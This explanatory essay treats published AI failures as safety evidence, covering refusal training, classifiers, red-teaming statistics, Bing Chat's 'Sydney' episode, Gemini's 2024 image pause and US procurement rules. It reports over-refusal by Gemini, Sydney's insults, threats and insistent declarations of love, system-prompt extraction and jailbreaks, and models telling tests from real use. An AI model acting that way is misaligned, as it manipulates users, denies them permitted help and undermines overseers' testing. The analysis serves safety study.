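# Published failures of AI models as evidence about safety, and how developers change refusal policies in response

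## What a published failure can show, and how models refuse

A published failure is an unwanted output or action of a deployed AI model that someone makes public. Journalists, researchers, campaign groups, government auditors and the companies that build the models may all publish such failures. Most of the models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Developers then train them further to answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that offer them write policies on what the models may produce and build safeguards to enforce those policies, but the safeguards sometimes fail.

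Muse, a chatbot from Meta, is a recent example. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) reported on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Muse generated explicit roleplay and images resembling real women, even when the women tested it themselves. These outputs show that Muse can produce such material. By themselves, they do not show how often it does so, which matters for judging whether Muse is unsafe, or which part of Meta's system let the material through, which matters for deciding what Meta should change.

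### How a deployed model comes to refuse

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a user asks. The tendency to refuse comes first from safety training, in which the developer teaches the model itself which requests to decline. According to reporting by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel, summarised in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »* (Guillaud, 2026), the developer rewards the model for refusing dangerous questions and penalises it for refusing harmless ones. Without the penalty, the model would learn to refuse everything. Researchers call the refusal or blocking of a harmless request over-refusal.

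Training of this kind makes a model likely to refuse but does not guarantee it. A language model picks each next word with some probability, so it may occasionally answer a question it nearly always refuses. When the health policy researcher Ryan McBain, whose work Guillaud describes, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, it generally refused but sometimes did not.

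The company running a chatbot service usually gives the trained model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message and sets the chatbot's role, tone and limits. The company can change these instructions quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the model.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one classifier that checks requests and another that checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and harmful kinds of content. When a new threat appears, the company can amend the list and generate new examples.

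Running strong classifiers on all traffic takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor system in which a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. Developers deliberately accept some mistaken blocks, called false positives, as a safety margin.

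Red teamers, who test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, also spent more than 1,700 hours on Perez and Sharma's system. They were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Nobody found one that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an attack that worked on one or two of the eight questions.

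Account enforcement acts on the user rather than the answer. A provider can ban an account and, in severe cases, notify the authorities. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, the forum writer hadad (2026) argues that such steps should be left to the provider, and that the AI system should stop at a plain refusal message or a plain block. Hadad's examples include an AI agent that locked someone out of their own system.

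None of these layers catches everything. People in the industry compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, which developers stack in the hope that the holes don't line up.

The model is therefore one part of a product, and it can behave quite differently in different products. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five well-known models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded for risk. They asked each model every question 100 times, both through the public chatbot and through the API, the direct connection that other companies use to build on a model. On the very high-risk questions, the models gave direct answers 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the public chatbots.

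The gap sometimes ran the other way. Across all the questions, Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its public version. A direct answer is also not always a bad one. When a person with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, Cantor and colleagues count a referral to a crisis line as direct, and refusing to advise that person at all is one of the worst kinds of over-refusal. Still, the main result matters for anyone who reads about failures in the news, because a journalist who tests the public chatbot and a researcher who tests the API may correctly report opposite findings about what is nominally the same model.

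### What one failure proves

If a company claims that its model never gives instructions for making a certain weapon, one authentic transcript of it doing so refutes the claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that finds examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without trying to count them. Measuring a failure rate requires a fixed procedure, a rule for what counts as a failure, and a record of every attempt, including those that produced no failure.

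A simple formula connects the two. If a prohibited output appears with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.1%, or one failure per thousand tries, someone who tries once will almost certainly see a refusal. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and at 5,000 tries the chance is above 99%. So a company's claim that its model refuses 99.9% of such requests and a persistent critic's claim to have made it fail can both be true.

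Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five small models that anyone can download. They asked each model 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak. For each question, they first generated one answer by choosing the model's most likely next word at every step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers from the model.

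| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rise in the last column may come from the automated judge that scored the answers, since even a very good judge makes mistakes over 10,000 answers. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of questions as failures for a model that never failed. But the arithmetic also predicts more failures with more tries, and 10,000 tries is a small number for a popular service. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

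Repeated attempts can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method counted as succeeding on a question if the highest-scoring of 392 answers was harmful, while the other method got only one answer per question. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be, regardless of which method produced them.

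The same formula can also bound the failure rate when a tester sees no failures. If 1,000 independent attempts produce none, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3/n for n attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to commonly used test sets, including the well-known AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in a thousand tries would pass all 520 59.4% of the time, and one that fails once in ten thousand would do so 94.9% of the time. A clean result is therefore informative about common kinds of harm but close to worthless for rare and catastrophic ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common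 for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release.

A single failure, like a clean test, proves little about how often a model fails. Kaur calculates how far one failure in 520 prompts should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a model fails at a given rate and that it fails half as often. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the failure multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by only about 1.5. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it favours the *safer* hypothesis by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate would have failed about five times. A reproduced failure does show that the model can produce the output, whereas no number of refusals is strong evidence that it can't.

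All of this assumes independent tries at a fixed rate, but a skilled tester adjusts each prompt based on the last answer. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. Prompts also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own probability of producing the unwanted output. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of each prompt's chance of not causing one, and a few unusually effective prompts often account for much of the risk. A failure rate therefore depends on the method of testing, including the testers and the scoring rule, as well as on the model.

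### Which failures reach the public

The number of published failures depends on how many people tried to produce them and how shareable the results were, as well as on the model. People share striking answers and rarely report refusals. Suppose 10,000 people each try once to get a shocking answer from a model that gives one 0.1% of the time. About ten will succeed, and everyone else will see those ten answers but none of the 9,990 refusals. A model that failed a tenth as often would produce about one shocking answer, which might be shared just as widely.

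The selection also leaves out some failures. A criminal who gets real help from a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a person harmed by a chatbot may not want to publish the conversation. Over-refusals are mostly too dull to share, so a developer that tightens its filters after a scandal may hear little about the harmless requests it now blocks. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the questions in advance and counting every answer, as Cantor and colleagues did with their 30,000, but most published cases do not come from studies like that.

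### Four things a failure can concern

Some failures do little more than embarrass the company. In September 2026, a clip circulated in which ChatGPT's voice mode repeatedly said that the word "seventeen" contains three e's, even after spelling it out. The voice had told the user that it ran on GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice product used an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. The clip was fair criticism of the product but poor evidence about GPT-6, and the error harmed no one.

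Even researchers sometimes misjudge whether an output breaches a developer's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" test prompts that another group had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly allowed. A model that answers the allowed prompts will score worse on the test without breaking its developer's policy.

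Capability gain, also called uplift, is what a user can do with the model's output that they could not have done with other available tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) complains that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could manage using an ordinary web search. A screenshot of a page of chemistry, however alarming or dull, cannot show whether the page repeats a textbook or supplies the step a would-be poisoner was missing. Determining that takes a specialist, and preferably an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not.

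A failure may also harm a user or someone the output depicts, as with the women in the Muse story. Showing this requires evidence of what happened to the person and whether the model's output contributed to it. Output that causes such harm may not look like a failure. A long series of warm, agreeable replies to someone in crisis may do more damage than a slur, though no single reply would be newsworthy.

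Reputational pressure should track embarrassment more closely than capability gain or harm to users. Anyone can recognise an embarrassing output at once, and it harms the company directly. Capability gain takes expertise to assess, harm to users can take months to establish, and both mostly affect people outside the company. One would therefore expect developers to change their refusals faster after the failures that look worst than after those that do the most damage. The cases from 2023 to 2026 could count against this expectation. If a developer acted at once on a technical finding few people had noticed, or left a viral embarrassment alone, that would be evidence that something other than reputation was driving its decisions.

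## Bing Chat's published conversations and the limits Microsoft set

Before Bing Chat, Microsoft and Meta had each responded to a published failure by taking the whole system offline. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that adapted its replies to what people wrote to it. Users sent it abusive messages, it began posting racist and sexist ones, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

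In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on material including 48 million scientific papers. Vice reported that academics who tried it found that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. It also over-refused, returning nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automated filters. Meta took the demo down after three days, on 17 November, though The Conversation noted that anyone could still get the model's code.

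Galactica was not clearly worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later and kept online even though it also made things up. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica fabricated less than other models and that Meta had misjudged what people would expect of a research demo. A member of the Galactica team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), blamed an overstretched group of eight for releasing a base model "without checks". A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and decline requests. Meta made researchers apply for access to its next model, Llama, but someone leaked it a week after its release.

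### The conversations

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The chatbot appeared beside the Bing search box and ran on an OpenAI model, which Microsoft later confirmed was GPT-4. In the launch post, Microsoft (2023) promised safeguards against harmful content and said it would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks.

The first embarrassment came from a technical attack. Within days, users got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt, which included the internal codename Sydney. Most of the later cases came from conversation. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was testing the chatbot when it began complaining about news coverage of its errors. According to GBH (2023), it went on to call O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, and to compare him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. A growing number of users were reporting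 similar abuse, as O'Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?*

Microsoft declined to comment further, so the agency printed a comment from the chatbot, which Willison (2023) reproduces. The comment included a request not to "cherry-pick the negative examples". Cherry-picking was a real problem with the evidence, but a language model can produce that complaint whether or not it is justified.

In the best-known conversation, on the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* talked to Bing Chat for two hours. His column appeared on 16 February, and The Irish Times reprinted it as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023). Roose first asked for the chatbot's codename and instructions, which it declined to give. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind where people hide their darkest desires, and pressed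 the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that such a self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose asked what the shadow self would do if it could take any action, the answer included engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. That message appeared, then was replaced by a generic error message.

After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It kept returning to the subject for most of the next hour, even when he tried to change it, and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible shopping advice with links, then went back to asking for his love.

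### Microsoft's explanation and the cap

Microsoft began to explain the problem the night before Roose's column appeared, in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which GeekWire dates to Wednesday 15 February. The company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers outside its "designed tone". It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also said that 71% of ratings on the AI-powered answers were positive, and that most users would never see the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

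The explanation fits the way the system worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures, each reply depended on the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and any search results. Once a conversation had turned hostile or romantic, that text became part of the input for the next reply, and a language model tends to continue in the style of its input. As the conversation grew, the system prompt stayed about the same length and so became a smaller share of the input. A limit on turns forces users to clear the history, which removes the earlier text from the input.

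On Friday 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation and one day after his column, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply (*The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). It said about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later, Microsoft attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" and raised them slightly because many testers wanted longer chats back (*The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*). Digital Trends (2023) and Neowin, in *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), reported the later increases.

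| From | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February 2023 | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March 2023 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 |

By September, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin was saying that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit mostly slowed down bots (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). Microsoft had renamed the product Copilot by 2 April 2024, when it removed both limits for paying business customers (Microsoft, 2024).

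The cap was the most visible of several changes. Microsoft also changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would refuse to discuss its own existence or sentience and would end any conversation in which it disagreed with the user. In *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, Steve Mollman of *Fortune* (2023) reported that the chatbot now answered questions about its feelings or about Sydney with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue. Engineers added tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Microsoft also let users choose a tone, from "Precise" to "Creative".

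### How much the transcripts proved

The conversations were almost certainly real. The *New York Times* published Roose's full transcript, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed the exchange with Roose without disputing it. The transcripts show that the chatbot could depart from its intended tone in ordinary English conversation. This matters more than a failure that takes specialist skill to produce, because a lonely or curious user could cause it by accident.

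The second half of Roose's transcript is stronger evidence than the first. In the first hour, he asked the chatbot to imagine a dark side, and it complied much as it would have written a villain's speech for a short story. It said it wanted to be free in answer to a hypothetical question, a detail that headlines can easily omit. The declarations of love are harder to excuse. Roose hadn't asked for them and repeatedly tried to stop them, although he acknowledged that his earlier questions may have contributed.

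The message was apparently deleted because a filter recognised a deadly virus and nuclear codes as dangerous subjects, though only after the text had reached the screen. The filter let through an hour of messages telling a married man that he didn't love his wife. Those messages contained nothing a filter for violence or hate would look for. The problem was mostly the repetition, which a classifier that checks one reply at a time is poorly suited to catching.

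Some of the chatbot's statements about itself were poor evidence. Zachary Comeau, a technology journalist, asked it what it had learned about him, and it mentioned an iPhone 14 that he had never brought up. When he challenged it, it said it had confused him with another user. Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, took this as a possible privacy problem. It would be a serious one if true, but a language model's explanation of its mistake is also generated text and can be just as wrong. Only Microsoft's logs could have shown whether the chatbot had confused two users.

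Nobody outside Microsoft knew how common such exchanges were. The company referred to a "handful of cases" but gave no count, definition or total number of sessions. Its figures on conversation length show how rarely people talked to the chatbot for as long as Roose did, but not how often long conversations went wrong. Microsoft did build a way to measure this, which it described in April 2023 without giving a failure rate. It simulated conversations between the chatbot and an artificial user, and GPT-4 labelled them for harmful content under guidelines the company had checked against human labels.

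Even a very low rate of such failures would have mattered at Bing's scale. By 4 May 2023, when Microsoft dropped the waitlist, users had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days (Microsoft, 2023). If one in a million had gone wrong as Roose's did, that would be about 500 conversations, nearly all of them with people who had no newspaper column in which to report them.

There was little evidence of harm. Roose had trouble sleeping, and the chatbot's insults were unpleasant to receive. It also threatened several people, including a student who had published its system prompt, but it could not carry out the threats because it could only search the web and write text. No published case showed that a conversation had injured anyone or helped a user to injure someone else. The chatbot's statements about a virus and nuclear codes expressed wishes but gave no instructions, so they did not make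 users more able to cause harm. On the evidence available in February 2023, the episode was mainly an embarrassment, though there was some reason to worry about how the same behaviour might affect a more vulnerable person.

### What the limit could fix

The main advantage of a cap on turns is speed. Microsoft could apply the cap to every user on the day of the announcement, without retraining the model or working out exactly what had gone wrong. Scott told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, and a blunt limit is a reasonable first step for a company that can't yet explain a failure.

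Like a classifier's safety margin, the original five-turn cap also blocked many harmless conversations to be sure of stopping a few bad ones. A Microsoft spokesperson told Comeau that 90% of sessions so far had fewer than 15 messages, so about 10% had 15 or more. Even if each turn counts as two messages, all of those sessions ran past five turns. The cap would therefore have interrupted at least one session in ten, although Microsoft had reported trouble only from about 15 *questions* onwards. The new stock refusals also left innocent questions about how the chatbot worked unanswered.

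Neither the cap nor a new system prompt changes what a model has learned, so Bing Chat could still produce hostile or romantic text if something in a short conversation led it that way. But by June Microsoft was allowing 30 turns, twice the length at which it had first seen trouble, and no comparable wave of transcripts followed that year. The less visible changes may have done more lasting good than the cap. Journalists may also have lost interest because another declaration of love would have been less newsworthy.

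OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* on 16 February, the same day as Roose's column. *How should AI systems behave* explained that human reviewers rate possible answers during the later stages of training, and it included part of their guidelines. On controversial subjects, reviewers were supposed to favour answers that describe several viewpoints and avoid taking a side. Requests to argue for a position were generally acceptable unless the result would be inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI also said it wanted to let users customise the model's behaviour within limits, and to seek public input on those limits. The document responded more to complaints about political bias in ChatGPT than to the Bing transcripts, but reviewer guidelines, unlike a turn limit, affect what a model learns to refuse.

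The timing of Microsoft's response supports the idea that publicity drives these changes. On 23 November 2022, a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had replied "You are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft later confirmed to the Verge that it had begun testing a chat feature under that codename in India in late 2020. The service representative who replied to Gupta seemed not to know what the chatbot was. Microsoft made no public change for twelve weeks, then acted within a day of Roose's column.

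The comparison isn't a clean one. Mollman could not verify Gupta's quotations, the chatbot ran on an earlier version of the system, and the complaint may never have reached the engineers. Still, it weakens Scott's claim that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had run red teaming before the launch and said afterwards that its internal tests would not typically include such long and intricate chats. That was a choice about what to test, and a public forum already held a reason to test it. Nor did the company slow down for long. On 22 February, less than a week after the cap, it was bringing the chatbot to smartphones, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*

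### After Sydney

The behaviour returned in February 2024, when users circulated prompts that made Copilot threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately tried to get past its safeguards and that people using the service as intended would not see such answers. If so, the failure had become harder to produce, since it now took a jailbreak rather than the patience and leading questions Roose had used.

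In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was unrelated to Bing, could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Roose. This was most likely because its training text included the many articles and transcripts published about the episode. Publishing the failure helped Microsoft's users by prompting a fix, but it also gave later models examples of Sydney's behavior to imitate.

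Bing Chat's old turn limits do not reflect how current chatbots work. But long conversations remained a weak point, and the cases that drew attention in 2025 involved chatbots that were too warm and agreeable with vulnerable users. That behavior is closer to Sydney's declarations of love than to its insults.

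## Gemini's images of people and Google's pause in 2024

A year after Microsoft limited Bing Chat's conversations, Google had to switch off part of its chatbot, Gemini. At the start of February 2024, Google had added image generation to Gemini, including images of people, using Imagen 2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Within three weeks, people were complaining about pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a later study of political bias in chatbots, reports that the false images also included US Founding Fathers and 19th-century senators. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for images of white people.

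On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The pictures had gone viral that week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The pause lasted about six months. On 28 August, Google announced that it would bring back images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used Gemini in English.

Anyone could produce these failures with a short request, without a jailbreak or a two-hour conversation, and see that the result was wrong. The pictures offended many people, but they gave nobody a dangerous capability, and they did little harm compared with the embarrassment they caused Google.

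### Google's two faults

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. It started with a problem Google had been trying to avoid. A request for "someone walking a dog" doesn't specify what the person looks like, so the system has to choose. An image model learns from existing pictures, so if most of the dog walkers in them are white, it will tend to draw white dog walkers. Because Google has users all over the world, it tuned Gemini to show a range of people.

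The first fault was that this tuning, as Raghavan admitted, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A request for a picture of a Viking doesn't mention race either, but the historical setting mostly determines what the person should look like. To handle both requests correctly, the system has to recognise when the context implies a person's race even though the user hasn't specified it.

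The second fault was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and had treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. Google had wanted a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" to get an image that matched the request.

Raghavan said in the post that the model grew too cautious "over time", but he didn't explain what had changed in the three weeks since launch. He also didn't specify whether "tuning" meant further training of the image model or instructions given to the chatbot that passes requests to it. The six-month pause and the new model hint at retraining, which is slower than changing instructions, but Google may just have wanted to be very sure before it tried again.

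### A rule that users tested first

Google had added a rule to prevent an embarrassment it knew about, and the rule caused a different one on requests that its designers apparently hadn't had in mind. This mistake is easy to make because the obvious way to test a new rule is with the requests it was written for. A tester who asked Gemini for ten pictures of football players and got a varied group would have concluded that the rule worked.

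A few tests would have revealed the problem if someone had thought to request the right pictures. The failures of most concern for safety may occur once in thousands of attempts, but this one followed from a general rule, so it probably affected a large share of the requests where the rule didn't belong. If Gemini got half the requests for historical Europeans wrong, someone who tried ten would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one bad picture.

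Google's response suggests that too few people had tested the feature before launch. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan promised extensive testing before images of people returned. Neither described what testing Google had done before the launch, so it is possible that a tester noticed the problem and Google released the feature anyway.

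The pause was a very broad refusal. For six months Gemini refused even requests it had been handling properly, such as pictures of football players and dog walkers, because Google couldn't yet separate them from the ones Gemini got wrong. Microsoft's five-turn cap worked similarly, but Microsoft began loosening it after four days.

Gemini's over-refusals attracted attention because they seemed to depend on race, with the chatbot declining to draw white people in particular. When Google blocked images of all people, over-refusals became far more common but much less newsworthy, because they applied to everyone.

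### Political bias or a tuning error

Critics accused Google of a "pro-diversity bias" in its culture, while others thought a well-meant attempt to show variety had gone wrong, as Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* noted at the time.

The best evidence for bias is that the reported errors mostly went in one direction. Gemini wrongly put people of colour into some scenes and wrongly left white people out of others. Raghavan said Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", which comes close to conceding that Gemini had done so. Pichai told staff that some of the responses had "shown bias". Google also chose to have Gemini show a range of people, and how far a company should correct for the make-up of its training pictures is partly a question of values.

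On the other hand, a picture of a Black Nazi soldier serves no obvious political purpose, and a company using Gemini to promote diversity would have had good reason to exclude that case. Google's account explains the picture easily, since a rule with no exception for historical subjects would apply to German soldiers of the 1940s as well as to dog walkers. Google also withdrew the feature within days, which would be odd if it had wanted such pictures.

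These readings conflict less than people arguing about them suggested. Google deliberately adopted a goal that some people consider political, then applied it carelessly. The images of Nazi soldiers are good evidence of the carelessness but poor evidence about the goal. Gemini's refusals to draw white people are harder to explain as a lack of exceptions. Google's explanation that the model was too cautious in general is weak, because such caution should have affected every group alike.

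Screenshots could not show how much Gemini's refusals differed by race. A better test would be to send the same request many times, changing only the word for race, and count the refusals for each group. This would show whether Gemini treated the groups differently, but not why.

### The executive order

On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after the pause, President Trump signed an executive order about AI models that the US government buys. He told an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), doesn't name Gemini, but its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order blames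 training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, which is more than Google admitted.

The order's second example is "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. Fox had run a headline in February 2024 about Gemini refusing to show the achievements of white people. The order may therefore have counted Google's two faults as failures of two different models, which would make the problem look more widespread than these cases showed.

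The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from *intentionally* building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Gemini's inaccurate images of Vikings would clearly have breached the first principle, but perhaps not the second if Google's account is right that it did not intend them.

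The order also covers language models, which it defines as models that produce natural-language responses. An image generator such as Imagen 2 falls outside that definition. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued detailed instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), and told agencies to apply them to image tools only "where practicable". Image generators, which prompted the order, are therefore among the products it affects least.

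Vendors mainly have to supply documents. For every language model it buys, an agency must request the acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that breach the principles. It can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the filters block, and the results of bias tests, including those with paired political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. Vought's instructions expire after two years unless the budget office renews them.

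Hickok (2026) criticised the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness here. Google could have handed over every document on the basic list in February 2024 without anyone discovering that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers, because it took a particular request to reveal this.

The government softened the terms further in 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had drafted a contract clause that banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, the GSA dropped the ban and asked vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and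 objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also capped what a vendor pays towards removing a model at 25% of the affected order.

The GSA kept some strong powers, though. The government can run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, said the softer wording reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call almost anything ideological and reject a vendor for it. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’*.

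The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon official sent out template contract language the next day and reminded purchasing staff that compliance with the order was mandatory.

### Whether the order changed the models

By late 2026, there was little sign that the order had changed how chatbots answer political questions. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asked each question three times, and compared the results with a similar study from 2024. The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, and only Grok, which its developer xAI markets as less restricted than its rivals, had clearly moved to the right. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, had publicly promised to "fix" an answer he disliked, so Grok's shift can be explained without the order. Gemini consistently refused to take the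 quizzes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often than the version before it.

Brookings probably ran these tests too early to detect an effect, since agencies didn't receive their instructions until December. The *Washington Post* tested chatbots again about eleven months after the order. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to each model and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

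Schaul limited every answer to 30 words, which left little room for a second point of view. But Gemini usually fit both sides within that limit, so the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers. One reporter did the main sorting by hand, and Schaul used the API instead of the public chatbots. OpenAI could not reproduce the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers that Gemini gave.

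The two studies disagree about Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings quiz, but in Schaul's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests. Its training may also have taught Arya to pick conservative options from a list without much affecting what it writes when there is no list. Either way, an agency checking a vendor's neutrality could get opposite results depending on which test it chose.

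Neither study can isolate the effect of the order. Brookings used the 2024 study's prompts to compare models from before and after the order, but developers change their models for many reasons, so even a clear shift such as Claude's extra refusals may have had another cause. Schaul tested models only after the order. Both studies were done before the GSA clause took effect. Gemini came closest to the even-handedness the order calls for, but Google had its own reasons to avoid political trouble after February 2024, and the other large developers' models were less even-handed under the same order.

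As a side effect of its balance, Gemini also gave arguments for and against when Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model he tested offered an argument for conquest.

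## DeepSeek R1 and the percentage of harmful requests answered

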